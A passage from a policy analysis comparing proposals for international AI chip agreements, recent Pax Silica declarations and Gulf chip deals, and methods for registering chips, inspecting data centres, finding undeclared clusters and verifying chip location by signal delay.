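O'Keefe would admit most states willing to keep all three commitments, and leaves open whether members must be democracies. Belfield thinks the Secure Chips Agreement needs active participation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies dominate the chip supply chain. Other states could then qualify to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues want every country to join, but would put the United States and China in charge.

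### Rules for members' own developers

Under O'Keefe's first commitment, members would apply consistent safety standards to frontier AI on their territory. Developers would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If the tests found none, the accord would not apply and ordinary national law would govern the model. If they found any, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could deploy the model. O'Keefe expects that basic technical safeguards and normal law enforcement would often be enough. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

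In this scheme, governments use compute only to choose which systems to examine, and they apply rules based on test results. This avoids a fixed FLOP threshold, which soon covers ordinary systems. But Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, when criminals or foreign agents could already steal it. Belfield therefore starts from a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP at the time of writing, which governments would raise as the technology advanced.

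Under Belfield's national rules, a developer would notify its government before a frontier training run and, in later years, submit evidence that the run would be acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. It would also have to protect the model against theft. Data-centre owners would report large facilities and large foreign computing jobs. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and regulators might eventually have the power to block its release. An International AI Agency, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would turn these national rules into common safeguards and check that members followed them. Governments could enforce the rules at home too by preventing a company that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

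Both proposals rely on governments to regulate in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that a government may be lenient with a national champion, or may develop frontier systems itself for national security. In the second case, the government would be regulating itself, and other members would have good reason to doubt its reports.

The second commitment O'Keefe proposes is to share benefits. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for other members, especially in the Global South. These could include cheap use of finished models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local staff, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead the design of the programmes, partly because some developing countries feel that similar schemes at the IAEA have not met their aims.

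O'Keefe warns that a member could also collect its benefits and then leave. The other members' loss would depend on what they had given it. They could end a country's access to a model hosted abroad on the day it left, but they could not easily recover chips or a copy of the model's weights. The safest benefits for the group are therefore those that leave recipients most dependent on it, which will not appeal to a country that wants its own AI industry.

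### A ceiling on training

O'Keefe and Belfield would let frontier development continue under conditions, while Scher and colleagues would halt it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect, because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody can recall the copies. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

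These limits are very low by current standards. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the banned level in just under three days. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The European Union's threshold is ten times higher, and a developer that crosses it may continue training.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government had declared to the technical body and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The limit is about 253,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in US export law. The new US rule on remote access starts at 12 million, about 47 times as much.

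Members would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and would need approval before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over the network.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 to match the training limits. 16 H100s running at 50% utilisation on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could do a small amount of training that ought to be monitored, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

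The limits would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the banned level. The draft therefore also prohibits some AI research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here.

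Allies could copy the register and the inspections in their own accord, but they would struggle to keep to the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Adding Japan or the Netherlands to the pause would not by itself change this much. Tight chip controls could lengthen the delay, although the United States loosened its own in January 2026. Once a Chinese developer caught up, members would face strong pressure to resume training. They could more easily keep promises to test models, protect them from theft and report large training runs, because these duties would delay developers much less.

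Including China would have its own drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and could expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They see no political will for it yet.

### Chips as a reward and a threat

Belfield takes the central idea of the Secure Chips Agreement from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The International AI Agency would assess a country's rules for frontier AI. A compliant country could import advanced chips in large quantities, while members would refuse to sell them to any other country until it complied. The restriction would apply only to the most advanced AI chips, which Belfield estimates are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

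Belfield would introduce the system in stages. Members would first give each chip a unique identity and set up a register of transfers, which could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would then record who was responsible for each chip at every step, audit suppliers at random, and require security features in new hardware. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final stage. Until then, the burden would fall mainly on companies, and a government that refused to take part would face no restrictions beyond existing export controls.

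Belfield thinks members would support the final stage out of self-interest. A country with plenty of chips and few rules would be a "compute haven", like a tax haven. Members would have little reason to supply it with chips, because it would draw developers away from countries that had accepted the burdens of regulation.

Under O'Keefe's third commitment, which has the same purpose, members would coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They could extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, and would then lose access to frontier hardware and software.

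Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Without this rule, a country could join, build chip factories and then withdraw. Members would normally not sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

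| Proposal | Who may join | What members give up | Chip access for members | Treatment of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Most willing states, around a core of US allies | Freedom to deploy dangerous models without common safeguards | Continued supply, plus shared benefits such as computing capacity | Export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and model weights |
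| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | States that adopt and follow common safeguards | Training runs that members consider too risky | Large purchases of the most advanced chips | No large purchases until they comply |
| The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues | All states, under US and Chinese leadership | Training above 10^24 FLOP, some AI research, and undeclared clusters above 16 H100s | Purchases normally approved, with clusters in monitored sites | Sales normally refused, with sanctions or disruption if they pursue superintelligence |

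Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides states into those that may possess a dangerous technology and those that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but had no effective rules for frontier AI when Belfield wrote, might resent limits on their purchases. Belfield's response to China is that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because American exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell H200s to China since January 2026, and none of the conditions requires China to regulate frontier AI.

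### When access is worth the price

A government deciding whether to join would have to compare the chips it could get as a member with those it could get anyway. Only the difference counts as a reason to join:

net gain = access inside − access outside + other benefits − cost of the rules

If non-members can buy the same chips under ordinary licences, the first two terms cancel out. Current American policy comes close to this. Singapore, a founding signatory of the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, signed the initiative's latest declaration on 15 November. The same day, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. Exporters may also seek licences to sell H200s to China, which is not a member.

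Exclusion would most harm a country that wanted to train frontier models. Belfield argues that such a country could not protect itself by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Suppose members cut it off when it had just enough chips for a leading training run. If the compute used for leading models kept doubling every six months, the rate Ansari reports, then after one year its stock would provide a quarter of the compute it needed, and after two years a sixteenth. But few countries are in this position, and those that are would also bear most of the burden of the rules.

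Most governments mainly want their companies and public services to run models that others have trained. They could promise to regulate frontier training while giving up almost nothing, since they have none to regulate. A cut-off would also hurt them more slowly, because their existing chips would go on working and they could download models with published weights. The poorest countries often lack the electricity and data centres to use many chips, so permission to buy them would be worth little. For them, O'Keefe's shared benefits would be the main reason to join, and O'Keefe notes that China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

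Access to chips is a weak incentive for countries that make them or supply the machines and memory they require. Belfield expects these countries to take part because they worry about dangerous AI, value their alliance with the United States, and do not want less regulated competitors to undercut them. O'Keefe adds that they may want formal procedures to restrain more powerful members. The Netherlands and South Korea have a clear interest in such procedures because the United States has applied its own export law to their equipment makers. But Europe may not be able to exploit ASML's monopoly fully. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

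The proposals offer the smallest reward to the United States, the country whose participation matters most. It has the least to gain from access because American companies design most AI chips and own most of the world's AI compute. It would gain mainly from other countries' restraint and from reliable help with export controls. It already gets some of that help through unilateral pressure, without accepting limits on its own developers.

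Access to chips should matter most to rich importers with large AI ambitions and no advanced chip industry, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though even they have alternatives. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the UAE increasingly works with China to develop its AI capacity, and expects American technology to face competition from other countries' own systems.

Chips also have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium, to which O'Keefe compares them. Cutting off a country's supply would affect its hospitals, banks and universities as well as its AI developers, and American companies would lose sales. Exclusion is therefore a severe threat, but members might hesitate to carry it out over a minor breach.

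### What governments have signed

The agreements governments have signed contain few of these duties. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Korea Times (2025) reports that the Netherlands and the UAE attended the summit but did not sign.

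Signatories to the *Pax Silica Declaration* "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government therefore keeps its own rules, and none owes another a particular number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that the initiative had no licensing requirements, and described this as a reversal of the Diffusion Framework, which had given each country a place in a system of licences.

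Pax Silica's membership has since grown quickly. techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, a newsletter on AI regulation, lists ten new signatories at a second summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* also lists Sweden as a signatory. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

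Taiwan has endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement but is not a formal signatory, Startmag reports. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar solution for their treaty, based on Taiwan's relationship with the NPT. Taiwan is not a party but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. An accord could therefore include the main manufacturer of AI chips without asking other members to recognise Taiwan as a state.

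By August, 35 countries had signed a second document from the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Bahrain, for example, signed it without having joined Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and intend to encourage investment in data centres and expand access to computing power. They also want to advance both closed and open-source models. Advancing open-source models would be hard to combine with O'Keefe's proposal to control the weights of high-risk models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once others have downloaded them.

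The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November focuses more on security. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission are not among them, and it is unconfirmed whether any have signed since.

The declaration is weaker than VOA's description of it as a promise to work together against theft and smuggling. In the full text, which Tulsa Today published, the signatories affirm that protecting sensitive technologies is "a shared endeavor", but do not commit to any particular measure. "Illicit transfer" appears only in the definition of those technologies, as one way hostile actors might gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The definition also mentions "misuse", which could cover how a member's own companies use their chips, but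 the signatories do not define the word, and the passage is about threats to their economies and national security.

The signatories resolved to set up five working groups, which would cover policies that favour innovation; the adoption of AI in important sectors; cooperation on supply chains; "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs; and the security and resilience of AI. The last group could discuss common standards for data centres or chips, but the declaration gives it no mandate to write them and no deadline. The signatories have not settled on a common vocabulary either. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, means artificial intelligence.

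None of the three documents sets a compute threshold, requires members to report or admit inspectors, or provides a penalty for breaking a promise. Their language on access to technology and on protecting it from hostile actors loosely matches two of O'Keefe's commitments, but they contain no counterpart to his first, safety regulation for frontier AI. The June statement instead favours a "pro-growth regulatory environment", though it also refers to "secure and trusted" AI. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and have objected to its exclusion of Canada and Mexico.

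### Pressure to choose a side

Membership requires so little of governments that they have had little reason not to join a competing group as well. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then joined China's rival AI framework. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the US State Department would tell the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both.

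*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a draft State Department letter's warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter calls the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment, not merely a "membership subscription", but never names China. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

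The letter would add a duty of loyalty to an agreement that has almost no other duties. A government could meet that duty by staying out of the Chinese framework, without regulating any chips. Enforcing it could also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan has significant reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and the purpose of Pax Silica is to secure such supplies. If the United States expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose a potential supplier and could push the country closer to China.

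China's public response has been restrained. VOA reports that when journalists asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not divide along ideological lines. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it did not aim to isolate any one country. The United States and China were also exploring ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. In September they had discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November.

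### Chip deals with the Gulf

Belfield's proposed exchange of chips for rules already exists on a smaller scale in bilateral deals between the United States and the Gulf states. In May 2025 the White House announced an AI partnership with the UAE. The Emirati government agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. It also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

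In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip purchases by G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements, which the department did not describe in detail. The announced terms for both countries were about keeping the technology secure and did not limit what either company could train.

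These approvals did not depend on membership of Pax Silica. The UAE joined on 14 January 2026, about two months after G42's approval. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, said that talks with Saudi Arabia were then only in their "early stages", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed the declaration, said that it would give his country access to technology "in a very structured way" and speed up American security reviews of its investments, though the declaration itself guarantees neither benefit.

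A binding accord would appeal to the UAE mainly because it would offer stability. A later administration could tighten a licence, and President Trump's statement on 20 November that American companies may not build data centres abroad shows how quickly the terms can change. But an accord would also give other governments a say over chips that the UAE now negotiates for directly with Washington. A wealthy buyer that can get 35,000 chips on its own terms has less reason to accept common terms, so each generous bilateral deal makes membership less attractive.

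## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Members would need to know how many chips exist and who holds them before they could offer chips to one country and refuse them to another. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be monitored. Members would therefore have to prevent violations at monitored sites (preventing escape), ensure every new chip goes to a monitored site (preventing uncontrolled acquisition), and find chips already outside the system (detecting hidden capacity).

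Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Governments know where monitored sites and chip factories are, and as a last resort they can cut off a site's power or halt a factory's production. They can still do this when the relevant clusters are small, although monitoring more clusters costs more. But inspectors have to find a hidden site before anyone can shut it down, and a small site leaves fewer traces and is similar in appearance to a larger number of ordinary buildings.

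This ranking covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, and it assumes that members carry out the controls on new chips properly. The smuggling cases show that some chips evade such controls even while a few firms make nearly all chips. Smuggling also makes detection harder. If members tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the accord began. Otherwise they would have to keep searching, because each year's sales could supply new hidden sites.

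### Following a chip from factory to scrap

TSMC makes many processors on each silicon wafer, and some fail testing, so a count has to start with wafers and reconcile them with the processors that work. Packaging then joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Each chip model uses a fixed amount of this memory, so deliveries from the three memory makers provide an independent check on how many chips the packager has finished.

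Chips become harder to follow once the designer sells them. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build most of Nvidia's chips into servers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be one of these firms, but the chips can take weeks or months more to start running in a data centre. In the meantime, Nvidia has recorded the sale but no data centre has the chips. Belfield's proposal to record who is responsible for each chip at every step would close this gap. The table shows how such a register could work. Its signatures are a possible design, not current practice.

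| Step | What the register would record | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started and processors that pass testing | Chip manufacturer and chip designer |
| Packaging | Processors and memory received, finished chips and their serial numbers | Packaging firm, with delivery figures from the memory makers |
| Sale | Serial numbers, buyer, destination and intended use | Seller and buyer, including any server builder |
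| Installation | Site, rack and date | Chip owner and data-centre operator |
| Repair, move or resale | Old and new holder, replacement chips, new location | Both holders, with government approval for sales outside the accord |
| Destruction | Serial numbers and method | Owner and an independent witness |

If the sender and recipient both sign for each delivery, investigators can find where chips went missing. For example, if a server builder reports delivering 1,000 chips and the data centre confirms 990, they know which handover to examine. Two companies that colluded could still file matching false reports, so members would also need to inspect sites.

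An owner could easily remove working chips from the register by reporting them as scrapped, and then sell them, unless a witness checked the serial numbers and watched the chips being destroyed. Many owners will soon have old chips to dispose of. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at between three and six years, so those sold in 2023 should reach the end of their lifespan between 2026 and 2029.

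Members would also have to agree on what counts as one chip, or a seller and a buyer could honestly report different quantities for the same shipment. In late 2025, Jensen Huang spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs sold outside China. Epoch AI counts three million, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces. Server names cause similar confusion. A "GB200" contains two GPUs, and a rack called the GB200 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, or 36 GB200s.

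### Declarations and inspections

Each member would declare its data centres and the chips in them when it joins. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few declarations would cover most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the rest, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to Chinese companies and many smaller owners. Chip owners and data centre operators should file separately, since they are often different companies. Oracle, for example, leases data centres and spends most of its investment budget on the equipment inside them. If its declaration did not match the landlord's, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

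In a routine inspection, officials check a site against its declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leaves. MIRI's *Summary* of that work compares these inspections to those under START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty between Washington and Moscow, and says they could begin almost immediately with current technology.

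A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another member suspects, declared or not. Six of the eight proposals include them. Companies would worry that a foreign inspector might learn trade secrets, but inspectors who only count chips don't need to see the code or data on them.

Inspectors also don't have to check every chip. Suppose that an operator has declared 10,000 and that some are missing. The inspectors pick entries at random from the declaration and look for each of those chips. Their chance of finding at least one missing is approximately:

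chance of detection = 1 − (1 − missing chips ÷ declared chips)^(number checked)

If 100 chips are missing and the inspectors check 300, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of discovering that chips are missing. The table gives results for other cases, taking into account that inspectors never check the same chip twice.

| Chips missing from 10,000 | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
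|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The result depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Checking 300 chips at a site with 100,000 would also give a 95% chance of detection if 1,000 were missing.

Taking a few chips from each of many sites would do little to help a company avoid detection. To assemble a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, a company could remove 1% of the chips from each of 100 sites that each hold 10,000. If inspectors visited only ten of those sites and checked 100 chips at each, they would have less than one chance in 20,000 of finding no chips missing.

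These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can tell a working chip from a replica, such as those alleged in the Super Micro case. An operator might also show inspectors the same chips at two sites on different days, which inspectors could prevent by matching serial numbers or visiting both sites at once. A missing chip may be away for repair, so its absence doesn't prove cheating, but the register would have to record the repair. Sampling chips at declared sites doesn't show whether undeclared sites exist.

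### How many chips there are

Members would check whether the declarations were complete by comparing them with the number of chips in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put this number at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", but Epoch AI's figure is in H100-equivalents. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. Inspectors count physical chips, so a register would need both the number of chips and their total in H100-equivalents.

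The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales mostly by dividing its revenue by the average price of its chips. For the period up to October 2025, this gave 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 460,000 fewer than Huang's disclosure implied. The estimate for the previous generation, Hopper, was 4.3 million, compared with the 4 million Huang reported. Nvidia discloses more about its sales than its competitors do. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They cover only the largest designers and include chips that owners have retired.

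Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI "traced" 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. "Traced" is too strong, because Epoch AI did not follow individual chips. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, used analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, and adjusted the results to fit their capital spending. A company could therefore have resold thousands of chips without any change in its estimated total.

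Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could find the owners of many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit offers little reassurance, because a cluster that large could exceed 10^26 FLOP within days. The limit could also be higher, because the ownership figures are estimates.

### Looking for undeclared sites

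Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million. The 15% probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which attributed about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents to 13 American sites in November 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that its data covered 26% of global AI compute at the end of March 2026, and its *AI data centers* gives 44%, across 86 sites, for September. The latest estimate, from its *Methodology* for the data-centre database, is 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

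A small research organisation has located data centres holding almost half of the world's AI compute, mostly from public sources. But few of the owners were trying to hide them. Companies had announced many of the sites, and most were in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of open sources.

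**Satellite images** reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has ordinary air conditioners.

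Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance is reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, but acknowledge that this figure comes from a single analysis. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This result does not show how often the classifier would mistake a factory for a data centre. In a search of a whole country, such false alarms could take up much of the investigators' time.

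Epoch AI's experience also suggests that finding a 10-megawatt site would be difficult. It usually learns of a data centre from a news story, an announcement or an existing database, then uses images to find the building. It looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It says its search may miss sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the figure given by Koopmanschap and Barten. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

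Once investigators have found a site, they can use images to estimate its size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much power the equipment they cool could use, and divides that by the power each chip needs. It believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. With an error of that size, the estimate for a site with 10,000 chips could fall anywhere between about 7,000 and 14,000. Images could therefore expose an operator who had declared only a tenth of its chips, but not one who had removed 100.

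**Electricity records** can help identify data centres in buildings that look ordinary from above. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. This is probably too low, but it still suggests a manageable number to investigate. At 0.1 megawatts, the load of about 100 H100s, there are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of American businesses use similar amounts of power.

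Utility records do not cover operators that generate all their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 still include fully off-grid power. But generating power on site leaves other evidence. In the United States, an operator needs an air-quality permit for gas turbines, and the application often includes the owner's name and building plans.

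**Sales records** help investigators work out how many chips are missing, even if they don't know where the chips are. If a company bought 20,000 chips and declared 12,000, it would have to explain what happened to the other 8,000. The records are less useful when a front company buys the chips and then disappears.

**Whistleblowers** can explain what a site is for, which is hard to tell from images or electricity bills. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note strong precedent for them. Employees could also report false declarations at known sites or unrecorded production at a chip factory. Members would need to protect people who reported their own government or a favoured national company, perhaps by offering them residence in another member state. The smallest sites would again be the hardest to find, because they employ fewer people.

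The methods have different weaknesses, so they work best in combination. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre disguised as a warehouse may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. They doubt that intercepting communications would help much, because most of the data exchanged during training stays inside the cluster. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment have to be close by, so investigators can use them to confirm suspicions about a particular site but not to search a whole country.

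Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an actively hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Even a cluster of 10,000 could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in less than a year.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on the chips and their supply chain rather than on secret data centres. They also note that developers are learning to spread training across several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention.

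Members of an allied accord could search their own territory more easily than that of other countries. At home, they have planning, tax and electricity records, and can send inspectors to a suspicious building. Outside the accord, they would depend on satellites, intelligence and sales records. Open sources can still provide some information there. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, an American site that is the world's largest. But researchers already knew about Horinger, so the estimate did not require finding a hidden site.

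### Chips sold before the accord

Members could record new chips as they left the factory. For older chips, they would have to reconstruct the history from sales records and compare it with the declarations:

unaccounted chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips destroyed − chips known to be outside the accord

Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium. For AI chips, a 1% error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. Members would need the manufacturers' serial numbers and delivery records to get even that close, given how far Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell was from Nvidia's disclosure.

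Some owners would have reasons not to declare their chips, especially if they had obtained them illegally. Members could let owners register chips without being prosecuted for a limited period. This would get more chips registered, but it would also reward companies that had broken export controls.

Chips sold before the accord began would matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If the world's total doubled each year after the accord began, the older chips would make up at most an eighth of it after three years, and owners would have retired many of them by then. But a hidden cluster would still be as fast as when its owner built it, and spare chips could keep it running longer. Members would also have to rely more on inspectors and external measurements for old chips, because many lack the security features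 that later hardware could have.

### Whether to exempt consumer GPUs

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and Epoch AI's count both exclude consumer GPUs, which people mostly buy for gaming. Including them would bring very large numbers of private buyers into the register. MIRI considers most GPUs made for use outside data centres too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects governments to revise the definition as AI methods improve.

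An exemption for individual buyers seems reasonable for now. If a gaming card had a quarter of the speed of an H100, a company would need 40,000 of them to match a cluster of 10,000 H100s, and would then have to connect them well enough to train a model. It would also need a building and a large power supply, so it would face many of the same risks of discovery as any other hidden site. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make consumer hardware more useful.

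Members could define the exemption by a card's performance. If it covered any card sold for gaming, a manufacturer could avoid the register by relabelling a powerful chip. Members could also require sellers to report bulk orders, so that a household could buy a card without registering it but a company buying 10,000 would appear in the records.

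## Checking where chips are

A register records where a chip is supposed to be, but members would have to check repeatedly that it was still there. Inspectors can visit only a few sites at a time. A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can also provide evidence of its location, and the main current proposals build on this.

### Measuring distance by delay

In 2024 *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined whether companies could locate AI chips by timing how long the chips take to reply to a message. It found this "delay-based" method much less precise than satellite positioning (GPS), but precise enough to help enforce export controls. With GPS, the chip's owner would control the receiver and could feed it a false signal.

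The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret cryptographic key and sends the result back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

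The owner cannot replay an old answer because the number changes each time. The signature is a simple form of attestation, in which a device uses a signed statement to prove its identity and, in fuller versions, what software it is running.

The distance follows from the speed of the signal:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. If the chip needs 2 of those 10 milliseconds to sign the number, the limit falls to 800 km. A cautious operator would subtract only the shortest time in which such a chip could sign, because subtracting more would make the limit too small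 and could place the chip in the wrong country.

### Why delay proves nearness but not distance

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, because the owner cannot reduce the time a signal needs to cover the distance. A slow reply proves very little, since a chip in the next building could wait before answering or its owner could send the reply by a roundabout route. The owner therefore has to show that the chip is in a permitted area. A chip that fails the test may be abroad or may have a poor connection, and someone has to find out which.

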